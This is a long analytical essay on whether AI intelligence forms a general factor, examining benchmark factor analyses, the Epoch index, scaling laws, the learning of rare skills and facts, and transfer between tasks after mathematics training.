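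In his own open letter, Alexander replies that he doesn't need a theory of intelligence. He says GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and he expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6. If the series continues, he argues, it will pass human intelligence at some point. He grants that progress must level off eventually but sees no compelling reason to expect that to happen just below the human level. He also accuses Pinker of having doubted further progress at each stage since GPT-2, although later models went on to solve problems that earlier ones couldn't solve.

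Alexander then turns to *g*, which Pinker has defended in people. He writes that psychologists have found a similar factor in rats, and that related work on primates, birds and comparisons across species also points to a general factor, perhaps one that depends on little more than the number of neurons. In AI, the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts, often without specific training in these tasks. Alexander suspects that a model's intelligence depends on its size and training data, much as an animal's depends on its neurons.

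The animal evidence counters Pinker's complaint that *g* describes only the narrow human range, but there are still exceptions. *Superintelligence is already here, today* mentions that chimpanzees have better working memory than people and that rabbits tell sounds apart more finely. The essay concludes that people are general intelligences with gaps, since nobody thinks less of human intelligence because of such exceptions. Its examples also show that a species can be far ahead overall while still behind in some abilities.

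Alexander disputes the idea that a many-sided quantity cannot be exceeded by citing a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which purports to prove that machines will never be larger than humans. Garfinkel and colleagues argue in the parody that size is not one quantity. Some people are tall and thin, and others are short and fat. A snake may be many feet long but only a few inches high, a bubble has a large surface and almost nothing inside, and a black hole can be extremely massive but very small. They conclude that it is naive to talk of machines "bigger than humans". Alexander responds that a cruise ship is bigger than a human. He says that words such as "big" and "smart" are vague in close cases but clear in extreme ones.

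The parody refutes Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A cruise ship is longer, taller, wider and heavier than a person, so it is bigger under any weighting of those measurements. Likewise, a machine that beat people at every ability would be smarter than people even if no general factor existed. But the comparison assumes that the machine will beat people at every ability, which is the point in dispute. A pipeline a metre across and a thousand kilometres long exceeds any person in length, volume and weight. Doubling its length would double all three, but the pipeline would still be only a metre high, less than the height of an adult.

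Pinker returns to intelligence in his second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), published on 23 November. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard, awards him a point for calling intelligence "a mechanism, not an elixir". On that view, the cruise ship is a poor analogy for AI. Shipbuilders know what to add to make a ship longer or heavier. If intelligence is a collection of mechanisms, someone has to know what to add for each problem, and they can't learn that from a model's record on other problems.

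Alexander replies that developers have repeatedly managed without knowing the answer. They made models larger, and the models gained abilities that nobody had engineered one by one. This fairly describes the change from GPT-2 to GPT-6, and it counts against Pinker's expectation that each advance would need its own technology. It is weaker evidence about abilities that left little trace in the training data. Pinker's remark about observation is more relevant to those, and it doesn't depend on whether intelligence is one thing. However well a system reasons, it needs the records to determine which of the clinic's claims the insurer refused last year.

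### Factor analysis of AI models

Alexander's main statistical source is *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024). They collected the scores of 77 openly available models on eight benchmarks, or standard tests, covering general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and the understanding of several languages. All 77 were base models, which have been pretrained but not refined further. The models came from 21 families, a family being a set of models that one developer trained in a similar way at different sizes.

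The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all eight benchmarks, so Ruan and colleagues call it general capability. The second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mostly programming. Within each model family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Using the components from models weaker than GPT-3.5, the researchers accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of steps towards a goal.

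A single factor explains about 80% of the variance in scores across eight benchmarks combined. Alexander overstates this result by applying it to "any benchmark", and Ruan and colleagues warn that such an analysis depends heavily on which models and tests it includes. Other researchers have nevertheless found a dominant factor with different choices of models and tests. Krakauer analysed major commercial and open models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used published scores for a larger group, and Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used a public leaderboard of open models.

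| Analysis | AI models | Tests | First factor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 benchmarks | Nearly 80% of the variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% of the variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% of the variance |
| Kearns | Open models on a leaderboard | 19 tasks, mostly language puzzles and reasoning | 72% of the variance the tasks share |

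These shares are higher than the 40 to 60% usual in people, partly because newer models do better at almost everything than models from a few years earlier, as a comparison of 2025 and 2020 models shows. The people in a psychologist's sample don't improve steadily by date of birth in this way. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyzed only how far each model lay above or below it. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so progress over time explains some of the general factor, but far from all of it.

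Model size also explains some of the correlation. Across the 19 tasks Kearns studied, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he controlled for each model's number of parameters. He concludes that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a stand-in for size, and so a poor measure of ability. Alexander thinks size is what makes a model intelligent, so he would draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Both readings fit the data, because a larger model might be better at everything either through some general skill or because it has more room for many particular ones.

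### Further dimensions

Some of these analyses also find more than one factor. Kearns noted that an ordinary factor analysis assumes a straight-line relation between ability and score, which cannot be right near 0% or 100%. When he assumed an S-shaped curve and included model size, he found three factors instead of a single dominant one, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. He attributes the improvement to separating ability from size. But a version with the curve but not size gave almost the same three shares, so most of the change seems to come from the curve. Larger models also tended to score higher on all three factors.

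If the extra factors describe real abilities, they should help predict results on new tasks. Kearns withheld each of the 19 tasks in turn and predicted its scores from the rest. His method was more accurate than that of Ruan and colleagues on 12 of the 19, but the average difference was small enough to be due to chance. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) divides what earlier studies called "language understanding" into separate skills, including general understanding and comprehension of long documents, and reports that these behave differently across tasks and models.

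Krakauer makes the boldest claim, that the general factor rose and then broke up as developers introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months and 64% among later ones. The last figure is based on four models, which Krakauer says are too few to confirm a second factor. Correlations also tend to shrink in any group whose members are close in ability. When he analysed all the models together on those four benchmarks, the first component's share stayed above 90% throughout.

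After he subtracted the general factor, leftover scores on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions still rose together, as did those on simple arithmetic problems and programming, while correlations between the two pairs were mostly negative. The leftover correlations averaged −0.24, which he reads as a sign of specialisation underneath the general factor. This average is weak evidence of specialisation, because when five tests contribute almost equally to the general factor, removing it forces each model's leftover scores to cancel out, and their correlations must then average about −1/4 even if the scores are pure noise. Only the grouping into pairs is informative, and part of that grouping weakened in the models of mid-2024.

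The results best fit a large common factor with smaller clusters of related abilities beneath it, much as in people. None of these studies supports Gardner's view that intelligences vary independently, or the view that one number describes everything a model can do.

The tests limit all of these analyses, however. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75% partly as a criticism of current benchmarks, since ten tests whose scores rise together may be measuring much the same thing. Benchmark designers also favour questions with checkable answers, on subjects where written material is plentiful, and training works well under those same conditions. No benchmark in these analyses tests anything like calming a frightened father, so the general factor they find is not direct evidence of whether that skill would rise with the others.

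### How Epoch builds its index

Alexander's other statistical source is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes a single score for each model. He calls it "a sort of IQ-type number for AI". The index allows comparisons between models from different years, which have rarely been tested on the same benchmarks because researchers replace old ones that have become too easy.

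*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains how Epoch joins the benchmarks into one scale. The approach is a form of item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In its usual form, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the known scores together.

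A made-up example shows how the joining works. Suppose *a* is 1 and an old test has a difficulty of 0. An early model scores 73% on the old test, so its capability is about 1. A second model scores 88% on the old test, so its capability is about 2. It scores 27% on a new test, so the new test's difficulty is about 1 higher than its capability, or 3. A recent model has taken only the new test and scored 50%, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, about 3. This places the recent model about two units above the early model, although they have taken no test in common.

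According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index draws on benchmarks for coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and agentic work. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. These anchors are a convention, like the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer, so the scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that estimated capability rises steadily with time even though the calculation uses no dates, which suggests that the index captures something real about progress.

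But the index cannot show that intelligence is one quantity, because Epoch's formula assumes a common factor by giving each model only one *C*. A model that is strong at programming and weak at writing may get the same score as a model with the opposite strengths. Evidence that a common factor exists has to come from studies such as those in the table, where the data could have shown that there wasn't one.

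### Abilities that rise together at different speeds

Even a perfect general factor is compatible with a large and lasting weakness. Suppose four generations of a model have these scores on two abilities, and a typical person scores 70 on both. The last two columns give the scores converted to the common scale used for correlations.

| Generation | Ability A | Ability B | A, converted | B, converted |
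|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | −1.34 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 40 | 4 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 60 | 6 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 80 | 8 | 1.34 | 1.34 |

After conversion, the two abilities have identical scores, so their correlation is 1 and a single factor explains 100% of the variance. But the model passed the human level at A in its fourth generation, while at B it is still 62 points short and gains 2 points a generation. At that rate it will need 31 more generations. The conversion removed the information that matters here because it divides each ability's scores by their own spread.

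Alexander responds to the uneven abilities of current models by arguing that, if AI keeps improving, it should eventually surpass people even where it is relatively weak. The example is consistent with this, since B does eventually reach that point, but if each generation took a year, it would do so more than three decades after A. A general factor can therefore support the claim that a weakness is temporary without showing that it will be overcome soon.

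An ability can also fail to improve at all without weakening the general factor. Suppose that learning one ability doesn't help a model with any other, and that a developer doubles the data for every recorded ability with each generation of models. The recorded abilities will improve together and correlate strongly, purely because the developer added data for all of them. An ability with no records will stay at zero, and because its score never changes, it won't correlate with anything or weaken the factor. An optimist who thinks transfer is strong and a sceptic who thinks developers simply collected more data for every recorded ability would therefore both expect a strong general factor.

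The estimate of 31 generations assumes a steady gain of 2 points per generation, but progress on real benchmarks often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first and then fast. If B's score instead began to double with each generation, it would reach 64 after three more generations and pass 70 at the fourth. B's correlation with A doesn't indicate which path is more likely, so a forecaster needs B's own record and some explanation of what makes B improve.

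## What scaling laws imply for rare skills

Scaling is the usual explanation of why models improve. When developers make a model larger and train it on more text with more computing power, it predicts text better, by an amount that researchers can forecast. Scaling optimists expect abilities to follow from better prediction. For abilities with few records, such as handling a billing code that a clinic uses once in ten years, their case depends on how much more data and computing power a model needs to learn them.

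### From "The Bitter Lesson" to a formula

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that across seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of a subject. In chess and Go, for example, programs that searched and learned overtook programs built on human expertise.

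A year later, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI expressed the idea mathematically for language models. They found that prediction error falls as a power law in the model's size, data and computing power, so each tenfold increase cuts the error by about the same fraction. The scaling hypothesis is that continuing to increase all three will lead to AGI.

Kaplan's group advised a developer with ten times the computing power to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for reducing the size of the training steps in every run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. To test their advice, Hoffmann and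 colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters (weights), on 1.4 trillion tokens. Across a large range of tests, it beat Gopher, which had used the same computing power on 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

They summarised their results in a scaling law:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*.

*L* is the average penalty per token, the −ln *p* that pretraining reduces. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the penalty that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can be certain of the next word. *A* / *N*^*α* is the extra penalty from a limited number of parameters, and *B* / *D*^*β* is the extra penalty from training on a limited amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *E* at 1.69, *A* at 406.4, *α* at 0.34, *B* at 410.7 and *β* at 0.28.

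The formula gives a penalty of about 1.94 for Chinchilla (1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163) and about 1.99 for Gopher (1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251). Gopher's is higher because the model, though large, was trained on too little text. Training a model ten times Chinchilla's size on ten times as much text would take about 100 times the computing power and roughly halve the avoidable part of the penalty, from 0.25 to 0.12.

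The constants are less certain than their decimal places suggest. For a model with a trillion parameters, this formula gives an optimum of 94 trillion tokens, while another of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods gives 26.5 trillion. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this rule minimises only the training penalty for a given training budget. Developers often train a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

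### What an average leaves out

The law predicts the average penalty over all tokens, not which skills a model will gain. Suppose a skill matters for one token in ten million, and a model without it gets an extra penalty of 5 on each of those tokens. Learning the skill would lower the average by 0.0000005, which is far too little to notice.

*What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that training with four-bit arithmetic, which saves computing power by rounding numbers coarsely, slowed the learning of rare facts, and that the average penalty did not reveal this slowdown. The models had fewer than 100 million parameters and the facts were invented biographies, so the effect on commercial models is unknown.

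### Learning skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model's knowledge consists of many separate units, called quanta. Each is a fact or small skill that the model has either learned or not. In this theory, models learn the most useful quanta first, and the *k*-th most common quantum is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^*s*, where *s* is greater than 1. Each new quantum causes a small jump in ability, and the average over many such jumps looks like a smooth curve.

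In a simple case, *s* = 2. Suppose the training text requires the most common skill a million times, the second most common 250,000 times, and so on, and that a model needs 100 examples to learn a skill.

| Skill's rank | Examples in the original text | Examples in 100 times as much text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 |
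| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |

The model learns the 100 most common skills from the original text. With 100 times as much text, it learns 1,000, or 10 times as many. In general, the number of skills learned grows in proportion to *D*^(1/*s*), where *D* is the amount of data.

The 900 new skills together account for only about 0.5% of the cases where the text requires any skill. The average penalty would therefore barely change even if the model's skills increased tenfold. This helps the optimists, since a small improvement in prediction may hide a large gain in breadth. But a model with a low average penalty may still lack thousands of skills.

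The example also shows that general scaling is a wasteful way to fill particular gaps. Teaching a model the 900 skills by collecting more of the same text takes about 163 million extra examples, while a developer who knew which skills were missing and could obtain examples of each would need about 81,000. Buying these targeted examples would be cheaper even if each cost hundreds of times as much as one scraped from the web, which may be one reason developers pay doctors to write and grade answers.

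Under the theory, no amount of scaling would teach a skill that never appears in the text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a version of the theory for a limited supply of text, in which repeated passes over the same text add no new rare skills.

The value *s* = 2 is only an illustration. Michaud and colleagues estimated *s* at about 1.08 from how error fell with size in Pythia, a family of open models, and at about 1.24 by another method. With those values, 100 times the data would yield about 70 or 41 times as many skills. A lower *s* means that a model gains more skills from the added data, but also that more of the total value lies in rare skills. To halve its avoidable error, a model would have to learn about 4,200 times as many skills if *s* = 1.083, the more exact form of the lower estimate, compared with twice as many if *s* = 2.

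### How well the theory fits

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each task was to determine whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones was odd or even. Small networks learned each task abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, and the average error fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the tasks to be separate.

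The results for real language models were less clear. When the researchers compared Pythia models of different sizes, predictions of most tokens improved in several steps instead of one. They suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta, but concede that learning may just be gradual. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by which weights training would adjust to improve each prediction. Many groups could be interpreted as skills, such as continuing a numerical sequence. The estimate of 1.24 comes from the sizes of these groups. Its uncertainty is at least 0.2, so it is consistent with 1.08 but does not confirm it.

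The theory also implies that the two exponents in the scaling law should be related by *β* = *α* / (1 + *α*). Hoffmann and colleagues' *α* of 0.34 gives a *β* of 0.25, fairly close to the 0.28 they found. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually predicts the benefit of extra parameters well but underestimates the benefit of longer training, as it does here.

Its most doubtful assumption is that skills are independent. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that some skills may build on others. If practicing one skill helps with another, a rare skill may need far fewer examples of its own.

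### Rarely mentioned facts

Facts are easier to count than skills, so they allow a more direct test of whether frequency matters. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a factual question and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand.

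Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. They deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and trained a smaller model from scratch on the remaining text. On questions that originally had many relevant documents, this model did much worse than an identical model trained on the full text, so having fewer relevant documents probably lowers accuracy.

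They also estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times its actual size, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That estimate is a poor guide to current models because it extends a straight line far beyond the data and dates from a time when the largest models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, compared with more than 10 trillion for GPT-6 Astra.

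Another of their results bears more directly on premise 4, that data are fragmented. They compared five large text collections assembled by different groups and found that the same facts were common or rare in all of them, with rank correlations between collections of 0.87 to 0.97. A developer who adds another general collection will therefore mostly get more examples of what the model already knows.

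Kandpal and colleagues found a cheaper remedy in retrieval, which lets a model look things up. When they gave models a paragraph containing the answer, the models no longer did worse on rare facts. A model with the insurer's rulebook doesn't need to have memorised the rare billing code. But retrieval only works for information that has been written down, so it can't supply what the doctor noticed but never recorded.

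More recent evidence on model size gives the optimists more support. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models by requesting ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checking whether the references were real. The topics ranged from subjects with millions of papers to subjects with fewer than 50. Among 16 models of known size, the number of parameters and the number of papers on the topic together explained 60% of the variance in quality. In the Llama family, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the quality score by about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all four families, a tenfold increase in papers raised it by about 0.08. At those rates, making a model ten times larger would offset a roughly 600-fold drop in the number of papers. The comparison is rough because the number of papers on a topic only approximates how often each fact appears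 in training.

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) inserted new tasks into ordinary training text at chosen frequencies and trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on it. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. Experiments with simpler networks suggested that this was because small models forget too quickly. A small network improves slightly each time it trains on a rare task, but it is still learning the common tasks, and training on those changes the same weights and erases the gain. Once a large network has mastered the common tasks, they hardly change its weights, so its progress on the rare task accumulates.

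If that is right, the number of examples a model needs falls as models grow, whereas the table assumed it was fixed. Extra text also can't always make up for a model's smaller size. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model with a billion parameters could never get its penalty below about 2.04, however much text it was trained on, while Chinchilla reached 1.94.

### OpenAI's figures for pretraining

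Developers usually keep their pretraining results secret, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published log-perplexities for a series of models in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity is another name for the average penalty *L*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct token has risen from 37% for GPT-3.5 to more than 45% for the newest models.

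All these figures are below Hoffmann and colleagues' supposed floor of 1.69 because the test material is computer code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test material as a fixed snapshot of company code, kept out of training.

Pachocki's main claim is that new abilities appear as this one number falls. GPT-4 could reason productively in steps, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be. His account supports the optimists, but it also confirms that developers can't tell from the number which abilities to expect.

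How much the models have improved depends on what a perfect predictor would score, which OpenAI says it doesn't know. If that score is 0.30 on this code, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed a quarter of the avoidable penalty. If it is 0.65, the same fall removed more than half.

Progress was also uneven. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the score changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the way the score was measured may have produced this pattern. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, after GPT-4, and longer tokens are harder to predict, so the flat stretch may hide some progress. The recent figures have some outside support. Microsoft reported that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on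 the same test with the same tokenizer, close to the score of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation. The series therefore doesn't show what extra size and data would have achieved without new ideas.

### Marcus's claim that pure scaling failed

Marcus (2025) argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that adding data and chips had failed to produce AGI and no longer brought the returns it once had. Part of his evidence was xAI's Grok 3, which used 15 times the computing power of Grok 2 but still described an earthquake in Montana that never happened and could not label the parts of a bicycle. He also noted that OpenAI had not yet produced GPT-5 as of February 2025.

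The scaling law predicts diminishing returns, so they do not contradict it. If all of Grok 3's extra computing power had gone into pretraining, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula would have predicted that the avoidable penalty would fall by about a third, leaving many errors. Marcus's examples are weaker evidence against the law than against people who treated it as a guarantee of AGI, such as Nando de Freitas of DeepMind, who wrote "The Game is Over!" in 2022.

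Marcus also seems to have been right about pretraining at OpenAI, which, according to thezvi, was then midway through a period of little progress. Models nevertheless kept improving, largely because developers trained them to reason at length before answering. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates that, without writing out any reasoning, the best models succeed about half the time on tasks that take people a little over three minutes. This task length has doubled roughly every year for six years, about half the pace for models that can reason first. Later training can also improve immediate answers, so not all of this progress comes from pretraining.

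Results since then rule out a general stall. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 12% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 4% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles with unfamiliar rules. The best scores are now 100% and 96%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini*. In late November 2026, thezvi reported that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859.

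A narrower prediction by Marcus has held up better. He expected the new reasoning methods to work well in mathematics and programming, where developers can generate huge amounts of verified data, and less well on open-ended problems. The thezvi post that reported the proof also called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing, though it quoted Dan Hendrycks, who thought Google's Gemini Neon wrote very well. About a week later, thezvi judged OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than earlier models but worse in many practical ways. These are personal impressions, but they fit a pattern in which better prediction of code improves some skills a lot and others little. OpenAI could test this by publishing a separate score for transcripts of doctors talking to frightened parents.

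## How far learning carries over to new tasks

Better prediction of code helps a clinic only if what a model learns from code also improves its work with patients, bills and frightened parents. Premise 3 is that it mostly doesn't. Transfer between tasks could make this premise false in two ways. A model trained on mathematics might be better at programming straight away, or it might start no better but need far fewer examples to learn programming. Either way, its developer would need to find less data.

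### Training on mathematics alone

Researchers can measure immediate transfer by training a model on one subject and testing it on others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open pretrained model with 14 billion parameters. They trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trained it to reproduce worked solutions token by token. A larger model wrote these solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. Another copy learned by RL, writing its own solutions and receiving feedback only on whether the final answer was right.

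On four mathematics tests, the average score rose from 28% to 50% with worked examples and to 54% with RL. The two copies differed more on other subjects. On four tests of science, programming, planning and healthcare knowledge, the average rose from 30% to 45% with worked examples and to 51% with RL. (The paper reports an average of 60% for RL, but the four scores it lists average 51%.) On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, the RL copy rose from 46% to 53%, while the copy trained on worked examples fell to 21%. Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 existing models and found the same advantage for RL across sizes and model families.

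One planning test, ACPBench, inflates these gains. The untrained model scored 10.7% on it, and the RL-trained copy scored 65.4%. But when another group gave the same untrained model the same test, it scored 54.3%, so most of the apparent improvement probably comes from how the first group posed or marked the questions. Without ACPBench, RL raised the average on the other three subjects by 9.5 points, while worked examples raised it by less than 1 point.

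The other group, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), repeated the experiment in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* with more tests and a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. They used 48,000 mathematics problems for RL and 40,000 worked solutions for the comparison. The table gives some of their results, in per cent.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen, worked examples | Qwen, RL | Gemma before | Gemma, worked examples | Gemma, RL |
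|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| ToolUse (choosing software tools) | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |

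RL again did less damage than worked examples, but it helped less widely than the earlier study suggested. Of the 14 tests outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight after RL and Gemma on four. After learning from worked examples, Gemma got worse on all 14, and both models scored exactly 0% on two tests. Guessing would usually score higher than that, so the models had probably stopped answering in the format the scoring program expected.

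The average benefit within each subject fades quickly outside mathematics. For Qwen, RL on mathematics added 12 points in mathematics, 2.8 in programming, and 2.7 in knowledge and planning, but subtracted 3.2 on general tests, such as following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Gemma gained 2.2 points in mathematics and 0.4 in programming, but lost 0.4 in knowledge and planning and 2.7 on general tests. These averages exclude CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, on which both models improved by more than 25 points. CoQA scores depend on how closely an answer's wording matches a reference, so the gains may reflect a change of style.

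The formula for effective data assumed that *t*, the useful fraction of other abilities' data, could not be negative. In these experiments it sometimes was, because training on one task made the model worse at another. Related subjects did help each other. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's mathematics training, its score rose from 23.6% to 30.2% on competition programming and from 33.1% to 46.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

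Both studies used models far smaller than commercial ones and trained them on one or two subjects. A model trained on hundreds of subjects at once would forget less and might gain more from overlap between them. The results count against the hope that training on mathematics and code alone will lead to general ability, but they don't show how far very broad training transfers.

### Why mathematics helps some tasks and hurts others

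RL might teach a model new ways to reason, or it might only make the model use its existing ways more often. In the second case, RL couldn't add an ability that was entirely missing after pretraining.

Cheng and colleagues gave each model 1,024 attempts at every problem in six tests. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries therefore has a 64% chance of at least one success in 1,024. Many attempts thus reveal abilities that a model has but rarely uses.

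On AIME 2024, RL on mathematics doubled Qwen's success rate on a single attempt, from 16% to 33%. But the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90% to 83%, so the model became more reliable but no longer found solutions to a few problems it could previously solve. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the model almost never solved before training, both rates rose, from 4% to 10% on a single attempt and from 34% to 51% for problems solved at least once.

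The researchers also compared the methods behind the answers to 240 questions, with 16 answers per question from each model. After RL, Qwen used an average of 2.66 distinct methods per question, down from 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a method that hadn't appeared in the 16 answers Qwen gave to the same question before RL. Some of those methods might have appeared if Qwen had made a thousand attempts before RL, so this doesn't settle whether RL created any of them.

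Cheng and colleagues explain the results with a theory in which a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. RL makes the strategies that succeed in training more likely, both on the training tasks and on any task that the model represents in a similar way. Suppose a model is equally likely to start by calculating or by asking a question, and mathematics training multiplies the odds of calculating by 100. On a task whose representation overlaps by half with that of the training problems, the theory implies that the odds rise by a factor of 100^0.5, or 10, so the model calculates first 91% of the time. This helps if the doctor wants her accounts checked, but not if a parent has forgotten to mention an important symptom and the model needs to ask about it.

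The theory also holds that worked examples strengthen only the strategy that the teacher happened to use, while RL strengthens every strategy that reaches a right answer. A Qwen model wrote the worked examples, which may be why they hurt Gemma more. If the theory is right, similarity between two tasks predicts how strongly training on one will affect the other, but not whether the effect will be good.

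### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The other form of transfer, learning a new task faster, is close to what François Chollet means by intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task reveals little by itself, because a developer can buy skill with enough data or build it in by hand. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Without its weighting terms, his measure for one task is roughly

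(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (built-in knowledge + experience),

averaged over many tasks. Suppose two trainees start with the same knowledge and reach the same accuracy at billing, one after 50 claims and the other after 5,000. A test of billing would rate them equally, but Chollet's measure puts the first far ahead.

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, a system with a huge number of skills may still not be general. Efficiency also determines how much fragmented data limit a system. A system that can learn from fifty claims could easily get them from one clinic's files, but 5,000 claims of a rare type may not exist anywhere.

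### Children and language models

Children need much less language than models do. By about age 13, a child has typically heard or read fewer than 100 million words. GPT-6 Astra was trained on 10 trillion or more tokens of text. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is at least 7.5 trillion words, or 75,000 times as many.

In 2023, Alex Warstadt and colleagues started the BabyLM Challenge to find out how much of this gap better training could close. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version, of text that includes transcribed speech and children's books. On the challenge's tests of grammar and language understanding, the best entries in the first year outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by starting with simple text, mostly without success. In 2024, entries that used more computing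 power tended to score higher, and no entry trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baseline models. Part of the winners' efficiency came from training on the same text many times, which children can't do, and the organisers later limited entrants to ten passes.

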